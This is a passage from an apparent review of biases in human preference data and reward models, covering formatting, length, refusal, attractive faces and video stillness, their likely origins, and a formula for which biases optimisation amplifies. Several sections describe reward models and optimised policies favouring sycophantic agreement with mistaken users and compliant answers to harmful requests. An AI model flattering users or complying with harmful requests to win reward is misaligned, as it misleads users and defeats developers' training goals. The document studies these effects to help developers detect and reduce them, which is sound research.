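The simplest check is to count an attribute in the winning and losing answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this for length and several kinds of formatting in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 picks the winner, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap was smaller in UltraFeedback (198 and 175), where GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness separately. Counting covers only the attributes an auditor thinks of, and, like the reward gap,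 it can't separate an attribute's effect from the effects of whatever accompanies it.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds the attributes automatically. In their terms, *measurable preferences* concern attributes that differ between the two answers in a pair, and *expressed preferences* concern attributes that predict which answer the annotators chose. If both answers in every pair used lists, the annotators' choices could not show whether they preferred lists.

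What a dataset can measure depends on how its developers generated the answers. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which the developers asked for four answers with diverse values. These differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. An auditor can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

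### From embeddings to readable features

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but a person can't tell what the difference is by looking at the numbers.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then compresses the difference into 32 numbers, called features, from which it is trained to rebuild the original 1,536. Only about four features are non-zero for a typical pair. These limits push each feature towards representing one recognisable trait on which the answers differ, and its sign shows which answer has more of that trait. For example, an emoji feature is positive if answer A uses emoji and answer B does not, and zero if neither does.

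The researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values for a feature and asked it to describe what distinguished the answers. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer in each fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features passed in an average dataset. The correlation averaged only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough and an auditor still has to read some of the pairs.

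The last step brings in the human choices. For each feature *j*, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here *z*ⱼ is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, βⱼ and γ, which are unrelated to optimisation strength. A positive βⱼ means that answers with more of the attribute tend to win. Including ℓ holds length fixed, which matters because formatting and detail both add words.

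Movva and colleagues convert each βⱼ into a change in win rate, which is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the attribute than the other answer, minus its chance when it has less. If nothing else favours either answer, a change of 19 percentage points means the answer with more of the attribute wins about 60% of the time.

The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might be the main factor in annotators' choices on those questions, and embeddings barely capture it. The method is therefore of little use for finding out whether annotators reward wrong answers.

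### Seven datasets compared

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven collections. Besides those already mentioned, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and the mixture of preference data used to train the Tulu 3 language models. The table gives some of the largest or most informative results.

| Dataset | Attribute of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Markdown headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
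| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Refusal of the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engagement with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Compliance with a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Refusal to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
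| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Tulu 3 | Fluent, coherent language | +43 |

The Markdown result fits the mild preference of Soumik's human annotators. Such averages can hide disagreement. Prose did badly overall in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs to lists.

The uncertainty result in HH-RLHF could help explain why reward models penalise hedged answers. But the feature combines honest doubt with dodging the question, and annotators have good reason to reject answers that dodge. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise both honest doubt and evasion.

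Community Alignment's annotators seem to have rejected advice about sustainability because it was irrelevant to the request. For example, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting or buying second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Their choices were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

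The datasets also contradict one another. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. As noted earlier, the two groups also disagreed about flippant jokes. Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, and the usual training objective does not model disagreement, so how the trained model scores these responses may depend on how much of each they include.

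### How far to trust the features

Movva and colleagues caution that their features only correlate with preferences, so annotators may choose responses with Markdown partly because better systems use more of it. They also point out that a reward model can learn a feature even if it didn't influence the annotators, so even a misleading correlation is worth finding.

The features also leave much of the data unexplained. On average, they predicted choices better than chance by 67% of the margin that a trained reward model achieved. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so an attribute's absence from the HH-RLHF list is only weak evidence that the annotators ignored it.

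Evidence is mixed on whether the method gives stable results. Movva and colleagues found similar features in HH-RLHF when they changed the embedding model or the random starting point. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) rebuilt the method for PRISM and Community Alignment and had difficulty reproducing the published features. Many of the features they found were near duplicates, whichever embedding model they tried.

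### Flipping 1,000 labels

Experiments that change the data give stronger evidence than correlations do. Movva and colleagues took the Chatbot Arena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a request and the other complied, often with sexual or otherwise harmful content. Voters had usually chosen the answer that complied. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these preference labels and trained a small reward model on the altered data.

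Changing the labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not change measurably. Since only the labels had changed, the original labels must have caused much of the model's preference for unsafe answers. The experiment does not show why people voted as they did.

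The same votes also determine chatbot rankings. After the researchers flipped the 1,000 labels and recalculated the ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A leaderboard's order can therefore depend on whether its operator accepts voters' dislike of refusals as a measure of quality.

Benchmarks also need to be checked for bias. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for superficial cues in labelled text and applies it to RewardBench 2. Without being told what to look for, the search found that length and formatting helped to identify the rejected answers in one part of the benchmark, so a reward model could get some of those pairs right from the layout alone. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant, though the search may have been unable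 to express the cues that mattered.

### The training data behind the Skywork reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases they had found in four reward models. They took 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, the dataset all four had been trained on, and recorded whether each answer had list structure, jargon and the other attributes. When only one answer in a pair had list structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

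The figure for lists is large enough for a reward model to learn from, though the structured answers may have been better in other ways. The figure for jargon may be little more than noise. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, just enough to include an even split.

Also, people did not make all of these choices, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports that 7,221 of the about 80,000 pairs came from the human-labelled dataset HelpSteer2 and that the Magpie portion is entirely synthetic. Some of the apparent human preference for lists may therefore come from a language model.

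In their matched pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, averaged over the five attributes, the correlation between having more of the attribute and winning was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward model's. When an attribute is either present or absent and the two versions are in random order, a correlation of *r* means that the version with the attribute wins in (1 + *r*)/2 of the pairs. The averages therefore correspond to people choosing that version about 44% of the time and the reward model choosing it about 68% of the time.

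This is good evidence that the reward model leaned towards these attributes more than people did. It does not support the paper's claim that the attributes predicted the model's choices nearly three times as well as they predicted people's. Some attributes predicted people's choices well individually, but people strongly favoured lists and strongly disliked jargon, and these preferences largely cancel out in an average.

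The correlations also do not show that the training data caused the difference. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training sample were close to those for people on the matched pairs. People tended to reject the longer and vaguer versions in those pairs, so the training labels apparently did not favour length or vagueness either. The reward models did, and a simple excess of long or vague winners in the training data cannot explain that. The models may have learned these preferences from some combination of attributes that the counts missed, or from the language models they were built on.

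### A small dose of biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They first removed every answer containing the format under study from UltraFeedback. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that one had lists or bold type, and labelled the formatted answer as the winner. After training, they tested each reward model on 200 similar pairs.

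| Biased pairs added | Reward model chose lists | Reward model chose bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not tested alone |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 or fewer. That was enough to turn almost no preference for or against lists into a strong preference for them.

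The design helps explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. The answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit those labels only by rewarding formatting. No other pairs counteracted this, because the researchers had removed formatted answers from the rest of the data. In Movva and colleagues' terms, formatting was not a measurable preference until the biased pairs were added. In ordinary data, some formatted answers lose because they are wrong or unhelpful, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect.

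Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deleting formatted answers does not fully remove a bias, since the model with no added pairs still chose bold type 57.5% of the time. That is only 15 more than half of the 200 pairs. Another of their models, trained after they deleted all pairs with bold type or lists, chose bold type 49% of the time. A clearer drawback is that deletion removed 57% of the training pairs and made the reward model less accurate.

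### Memorising who wrote the answer

A reward model can also learn facts about how a dataset was put together. To look for these, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice, the pair's memorisation score is

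$$M = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

Suppose the reward model gives a choice 90% probability when trained on it and 85% when trained without it. The score is the difference, 0.05, and the model could have predicted the choice from general rules. If the model gives the choice only 30% when trained without it, the score is 0.60, so the choice breaks the rules the model has learned and the model had to memorise it.

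The researchers then tested which facts about a pair predicted its score. In PRISM, the best predictor was which language models had written the two answers. The reward model was not given their names, but it could detect their styles, and its average scores ranked the 21 models much as users had. It tended to get a pair wrong when a usually popular model lost, unless that pair was in its training data.

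Guessing an answer's quality from its authorship is reasonable when some models write better answers than others, but it fails when a weaker model gives the better answer or when all the answers come from one source. It could also produce the kind of preference that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, which gave higher scores to text typical of a particular language model.

In Community Alignment, users with at most a secondary education stood out because the reward model did much worse on their choices when it had not trained on those choices. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, intended to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics and attribute the result to the recruitment round. But education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate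 an effect of recruitment from a real difference in what these users wanted.

For length and compliance, by contrast, the reward models preferred longer, more compliant answers in unseen pairs and memorised the exceptions, such as a one-word answer that won. Training accuracy can therefore hide a length bias, because a model that has memorised the exceptions appears to handle short answers well.

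These results probably overstate how much a typical reward model memorises. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. Their language model had only 1 billion parameters, but a 3-billion-parameter version gave similar results. The links between facts and scores are also correlational. They suggest testing reward models on data from language models or groups of users absent from training, because the shortcuts would still work on a random split of the same dataset.

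### Counting people in image data

The evidence on image datasets is more limited. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined who appears in the preferred pictures in HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2, and in Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore. White people accounted for 43% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, more than any other group. In Pick-a-Pic, annotators favoured women for 11 of the 18 activities with enough data, but coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

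The paper interprets the figures for White people as a strong preference, but whether they show one depends on which pictures the annotators could choose from. If 43% of the candidates showed White people, annotators who ignored race would still pick White people 43% of the time. A better test would count how often a picture of a White person wins when paired with a picture of someone of another race, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for lists.

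## Deciding whether the biases share an origin

Researchers have traced several biases to the people who labelled the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did so for lists and jargon, *DenseDPO* for slow videos, and Mannering and colleagues for attractive faces. Changing how developers collect preferences could reduce these biases together if they all come from that process, but biases with separate origins will each need their own remedy. Nobody appears to have tested whether the biases share an origin across text, images and video, but the separate studies already rule out some explanations.

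### The common-origin hypothesis

Raters often compare two whole outputs quickly, under instructions that hardly define "better". According to the common-origin hypothesis, these raters reward what they notice at once, such as a tidy layout or a handsome face, and give too little weight to what takes effort to check, such as a calculation or a small detail in the prompt. Judges trained on their choices would then learn the same bias in every medium.

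*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. It does not measure how many users do this.

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula makes the idea precise. Let Δ*q* be the difference in quality between outputs *A* and *B*, Δ*s* the difference in surface appeal, and *c* the share of the quality difference that the rater notices:

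$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c\,\Delta q + \Delta s)}}$$

Suppose output *A* is 1 point worse than output *B* in quality but 0.5 points more appealing. A hurried rater who notices a quarter of the quality difference picks *A* 56% of the time. A careful rater who notices all of it picks *A* 38% of the time, even though both raters give surface appeal the same weight. If the outputs were equally good, both raters would pick *A* equally often. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs some pairs in which the more appealing output is the worse one.

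If the biases come from a shortcut that raters use, each bias should appear in raters' choices before anyone trains a judge on those choices, and it should shrink when raters have more time or a narrower question. Models not trained on preferences should not have it. Judges trained on different collections of preferences should be biased in the same direction, because their raters would have used the same shortcut.

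### More time and narrower questions

The bias towards attractive faces comes closest to meeting all four predictions. As described earlier, people share it, asking about image quality seemed to weaken it, and CLIP showed no comparable pattern. ImageReward, the preference judge with the weakest bias, was trained on data from annotators who had to describe and score each picture before ranking. PickScore's training data came from Pick-a-Pic, where users were simply told to click the image they "personally prefer".

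The evidence about time is weaker. The slower participants' smaller bias may be due to chance, and people who choose to work slowly may differ from people who hurry. Mannering and colleagues also cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, in which participants saw pairs of real faces flashed on a screen and judged the more attractive ones to be more real. Haste cannot be the whole explanation, because Mannering and colleagues found a similar effect without flashing the faces.

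For text, the best clue is how Bharadwaj and colleagues collected their human choices. For most attributes, raters judged one pair per task, were expected to take three to four minutes, and had to justify their choice in writing. These unhurried raters tended to reject padding, whereas people choosing between ordinary chatbot answers pick the longer one slightly more often than not. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but it could also arise because extra words are more likely to be informative in ordinary answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward scores rise with length when the added words are informative, and that the rise levels off after roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) similarly found that annotators preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem.

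The same paper compared overall scores from two groups of people, one of which had first checked the answers for a fixed list of errors. It reports that annotators can be primed, so the way a developer sets up the task can change the labels. This does not establish whether an error checklist reduces any particular bias.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests that slower, more structured rating is not always better. Its annotators assessed legal work whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. They identified the intended quality more accurately when they compared two whole outputs, which took a median of 1.92 minutes, than when they scored outputs against an expert-written rubric, which took 4.73 minutes.

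This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because the better outputs were usually also longer. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. They point out that this figure does not measure bias, since a good legal answer may need more words to cover exceptions. But a rater who simply picked the longer document would also have done well, so the experiment cannot show whether raters quickly recognized quality or used length as a shortcut.

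### The outputs that raters compare

Careful raters could produce the same biases if the outputs they compared differed mainly in style. Two answers from one language model may contain the same facts and differ only in layout, leaving the rater nothing else to base a choice on. Movva and colleagues found that answers varied mostly in style in PRISM but more in content in Community Alignment. Judges trained on the two datasets could therefore learn different preferences even if the raters were equally careful.

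The video evidence favours this explanation. *DenseDPO* avoided most of the loss of movement by pairing clips with similar motion. Labellers comparing a clean slow clip with a distorted fast one had good reason to choose the clean one, however long they looked.

### The rater's condition

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labels may also reflect the state raters are in when they choose. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse or suicide, for example, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Let *p*₀ be the usual chance that raters prefer one answer, *f* the share of labels given under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. The average preference is then

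$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the preference by 15 percentage points in those labels, an overall preference of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. If many raters share an employer and a workload, their judgments may also be correlated, so a thousand raters might provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

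All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data, and the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from preference rating. Their planned pilot would check whether they can reliably measure a comforting style in the answers of three versions of one open model, but it could not show that strained raters caused that style. A direct test would need developers' private records of what each rater had seen and chosen over time.

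Individual choices vary from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This variation could be random, which would add noise without favouring any attribute. Strain would cause a bias only if it pushed many raters in the same direction. Even then, the framework's predictions concern emotional support, so it might help explain a bias towards agreeing with distressed users but would do little to explain one towards vivid colours or lists.

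### When the prompt's author also chooses the answer

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong, or the rater may share the mistake. The second explanation leads to their author-coupling conjecture. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the answer, and using labellers who did not write the prompts should produce less sycophantic judges.

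Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, and the available evidence is mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who had not written the questions, showed almost no preference for agreement, as the conjecture would predict. But people generally judge answers to their own prompts in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and validating answers had a much smaller advantage in Community Alignment. Writing the prompt is evidently not enough to produce a strong preference for agreement. A fair test would have each prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers.

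The conjecture also implies a different remedy from the common-origin hypothesis. Someone who believes a false claim may still believe it after reading both answers slowly, so extra time would do little good, but a different rater might help.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may have preferences before it is trained on any labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

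The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. But even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers (3.7 against 2.3 on average). The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Llama and Gemma in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words, including versions that had received only pretraining.

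To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. On the roughly 77,000 pairs in the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models narrowed, but only for about the first third of training. It took around 100,000 pairs from a second collection to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

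These experiments show that a judge's preferences don't come only from labels, but they cover only one-word answers about values. Christian and colleagues themselves think that preference training deals effectively with style and tone. Fein and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the base model's influence, because three of their reward models share the Skywork training pipeline but are built on different language models. All three penalised padding and often sided with mistaken users. The base model and its size seem to have affected the strength of these biases but not their direction.

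### What the judge adds

Comparing a judge's skew with the share of human votes can also make the judge seem to exaggerate a weak human preference that it has learned correctly. Suppose people choose the version with a list 55% of the time, whatever the question. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward model would score that version 0.2 points higher in every matched pair. Its skew would be 100%, because skew counts every higher score as a full win, however small the difference.

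An auditor can avoid this by converting each score difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and comparing the average with the human vote share. Comparisons based on skew alone, including those by Bharadwaj and colleagues, show that a judge picks an attribute more consistently than people do, but not that it gives the attribute more weight. The distinction matters little to a user who always receives the judge's top choice.

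Exaggeration also cannot turn a dislike into a preference, so it does not explain why the older Skywork reward models favoured length and vagueness. AI judges also do not always have a stronger bias than people. *PARIKSHA* (2024) found that both favoured longer answers in a multilingual evaluation, people slightly more than the judges.

Some judges fail because they cannot detect a difference that people see. Li, Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of the reward model they had started from. The classifier distinguished original videos from frozen ones with 96% accuracy, but from mildly stuttering ones with only 53%, which is close to chance. After further training without a separate motion input, the reward model still chose the original over the mildly stuttering version only 47% of the time. People almost always rejected the stuttering version, so human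 preferences are unlikely to be the cause.

A preference for slow video can arise in a judge trained only on still pictures, because slower scenes have less blur and so make better stills. *CachedSearch* (2026) generated videos with a method that saves computation by reusing earlier results, which slightly reduces motion. ImageReward, which scored eight still frames from each video, rated the videos made this way at least as high as the fully computed versions in about 60% of pairs. The average difference in score was small but favored the videos with reused results at all three settings tested, with 50 pairs for each.

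### Comparing the biases

The table compares the main biases with the predictions. "Stronger" means the judge picked the attribute more often than people did, subject to the caution about skew above. An empty cell means no study discussed so far provides a usable test.

| Bias towards | Seen in raters | Stronger in the judge than in raters | Changed by instructions | Direction the same across judges |
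|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes in ordinary answers, no for padding | Usually | | No, reversed in newer reward models |
| Lists and other formatting | Yes | Yes in most AI judges, no for lists in reward models | | Mostly |
| Jargon | No | Yes | | |
| Vagueness | No | Yes | | Yes, on average |
| Confident wording | Possibly | | | Yes, in five reward models |
| Agreement with the user | Weakly | Yes in AI judges, no in reward models | Slightly, through the judge's criteria | Mostly, though the strength varies |
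| The judge's own writing | | | No, it persisted without marking criteria | No, each judge favours a different writer |
| Attractive faces | Yes | | Probably, through the raters' wording | Yes, in five image judges |
| Race or gender of the person shown | Unclear | | | Partly for race, no for gender |
| Vivid colour, brightness and detail | Not in PickScore's data | | | No |
| Stillness in video | Only when motion comes with flaws | Yes | | No |

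The bias toward attractive faces fits the hypothesis best, though only one marginal result shows an effect of instructions. Formatting is the next most promising case, since people and most judges have the same preference. Confident wording might be a similar case, but the human evidence doesn't separate honest doubt from evasive answers. Nobody has checked whether raters who work more slowly or answer a narrower question would show less bias toward formatting or confident wording.

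Jargon and padding are harder to classify. The raters who rejected them worked slowly, and hurried raters might choose differently. Hurried raters might well mistake jargon for expertise, and the training labels did favour jargon very slightly. The labels did not favour length or vagueness, which is evidence against the hypothesis for those two biases in the older Skywork reward models.

Haste among raters only partly explains the bias toward agreeing with the user. Raters show a weak preference for agreement, which could be where the bias starts, but haste does not explain why AI judges favour it so much more. A preference for longer answers does not explain it either. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that sycophancy tends to accompany shorter answers, so a rater who always picked the longer answer would, if anything, choose fewer sycophantic ones. If the biases toward length and agreement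 share an origin, it must be broader than a single visible cue.

Self-preference clearly falls outside the hypothesis, because human raters have no reason to favour a particular model's phrasing and each judge favours different writing. Reward models' preference for familiar styles is different, because they could have learned it from labels if one model's answers often won.

The opposite colour preferences of HPSv2 and PickScore also count against a universal shortcut. HPSv2 favours vivid pictures, but if loose instructions made people reward whatever catches the eye, PickScore should favour them most, since its raters had the loosest instructions. HPSv2's annotators followed written guidelines that put beauty ahead of matching the prompt, so their choices may reflect those guidelines rather than haste. The two collections also used different pictures and people, so the contrast cannot isolate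 the effect of the instructions.

The reversed length bias is a weaker objection, because the original preference for length could still have come from hurried raters if developers later overcorrected for it. But the reversal shows that the direction of a judge's final bias depends on what developers do with the labels, so an auditor cannot infer it from human habits alone.

CLIP's results show that part of the racial bias is present without preference training, and the counts in *From Preferences to Prejudice* do not establish that raters added to it. The bias toward stillness has at least three plausible sources, none of which requires raters to hurry: motion is paired with flaws, judges miss a loss of motion, and judges look only at separate frames.

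### An experiment on the remaining cases

An experiment could settle most of the open cases by randomly assigning raters different time limits and instructions. Some raters would have 15 seconds for each pair, while others would have several minutes and have to write a reason. Within each group, half would say which output they preferred and half would answer a narrower question, such as which answer is more accurate or which picture better fits the prompt. All four groups would see the same pairs, each testing one attribute: formatting, confident wording, jargon, padding, agreement or attractive faces. In some pairs the outputs would be equally good apart from the attribute, and in others the output with the attribute would be worse.

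To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often raters choose the attribute, a study would need about 390 independent votes per group for each bias and type of pair. For six biases, two types of pair and four groups, that comes to nearly 19,000 votes, far fewer than any of the main image datasets contains.

The researchers would then need to collect more labels from each group and use them to train otherwise identical reward models, with at least two base models. If a bias shrank in the slower raters and in the reward models trained on their choices, haste would be a cause. If it shrank in the raters but not in the reward models, the base model or the training would be the more likely source. If it did not shrink in the raters even when the more appealing output was clearly worse, that would mean they value the attribute that much, and giving them more time would not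 help.

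## Predicting which biases optimisation will amplify

Developers who know a judge's biases before training a model against it also need to know which ones the training will amplify. Shapira and colleagues derive a rule that predicts this from the judge's scores for outputs the base policy already produces. They developed the rule to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any attribute.

### How optimisation reweights outputs

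For each prompt, the policy that best balances a high average score against the penalty for moving away from the base policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the base policy's outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's original probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score. With β = 1, an extra point makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and with β = 2 it makes it 7.4 times as likely.

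No policy can do better than π_β, because for any policy π the objective equals a constant minus KL(π‖π_β)/β. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β.

To follow a single attribute, let *p* be the share of the base policy's outputs that have it. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(β*r*) among outputs with the attribute, and *m*₀ the average among outputs without it. After optimisation the share is *pm*₁/*Z*, and subtracting *p* gives the change:

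$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The attribute therefore grows exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. For an attribute *g* measured on a scale, such as length, the same calculation gives a covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the attribute tend to have larger exponential weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

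Suppose 30% of outputs have an attribute that always adds *d* points to the score, and that outputs with and without it do not otherwise differ as groups. Optimisation multiplies the attribute's odds, initially 30 to 70, by *e*^(β*d*). The middle column below shows the result.

| β*d* | Share if it starts at 1% | Share if it starts at 30% | Share if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 54% | 98.1% |
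| 2 | 6.9% | 76% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 17% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

When β is small, *e*^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

Under weak optimisation pressure, an attribute becomes more common if outputs that have it score higher on average than outputs that don't. With β*d* = 0.1, the approximation predicts that the share of outputs with the attribute will rise from 30% to 32.1%, which matches the exact result.

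### Why correlation matters here

The reward gap between outputs with and without an attribute is the right measure for predicting whether optimisation will amplify that attribute, because optimisation favours whole outputs, including all their attributes. The gap is a poor test of whether the judge rewards the attribute itself, since the attribute may be correlated with others that affect the reward.

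The hypothetical judge from earlier gives 2 points for a correct answer and ignores length, and 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct. If half the answers are long to begin with, optimising at β = 1 raises that share to 63%, even though the judge has no length bias. An auditor therefore needs both tests, using matched pairs to find out what the judge rewards and the reward gap to find out which features will become more common. The auditor has to measure the gap between answers to the same prompt, because optimisation shifts probability among those answers.

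### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, an output wins if none of the other *N* − 1 draws scores higher. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than *y*. The chance that *y* beats all the other draws is then *U*(*y*)^(*N*−1), and Shapira and colleagues show that the attribute changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

If every output with the attribute outranks every output without it, best-of-*N* selects an output without the attribute only when all *N* draws lack it. For an attribute present in 30% of outputs, best-of-4 raises the share to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same share as retraining with β*d* = 2 gives. Best-of-16 raises it to 99.7%.

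Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N. A lead of 0.01 points has the same effect as a lead of 5 if it decides every comparison. Retraining with β = 1 on a lead of 0.01 would raise the share of outputs with the favoured feature only from 30% to 30.2%. A slight but consistent preference is therefore a greater concern for a developer who plans to use best-of-N than for one who plans to retrain.

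### Rare attributes and rare scores

When the base policy never or always shows an attribute, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so optimisation cannot amplify that attribute. Shapira and colleagues point out that there is almost no sycophancy to amplify when the base policy answers correctly whatever the user believes.

However, a rare attribute is safe only under weak optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose base probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%. The rare output scores highest because of a feature unrelated to its quality. Scores and quality are positively correlated in the base policy, so the judge looks informative, but strong optimisation still shifts probability to the rare output. By the formula above, the rare output becomes more likely than a common one when β times its score lead over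 that output exceeds about 3.2.

Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces could work in the same way. If a generator hardly ever produces them, a judge picking the best of four outputs would probably never see any, but long training might lead the generator to start using them.

Rare scores can also make a bias change in the opposite direction to the one the reward gap suggests, as Shapira and colleagues prove with a simple construction. In a version with invented numbers, 30% of answers are sycophantic. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 4, while all the other answers score 1. The reward gap is −0.96, which suggests that optimisation will reduce sycophancy. At β = 1, sycophancy does fall, to 19%. At β = 2, the few sycophantic answers that score 4 gain enough weight to raise it to 64%.

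Those answers make up 0.3% of all answers, so an auditor who drew 16 answers to a prompt would have less than a 5% chance of seeing one. A reassuring gap measured on a small sample is therefore weak evidence of what will happen under strong optimisation.

### Measuring the gap for sycophancy

The rule is a mathematical identity, so experiments only need to establish how often reward models favour agreement and whether an auditor can measure the gap well enough to make useful predictions. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's previous answer with "Are you sure?"

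For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three models, which range from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

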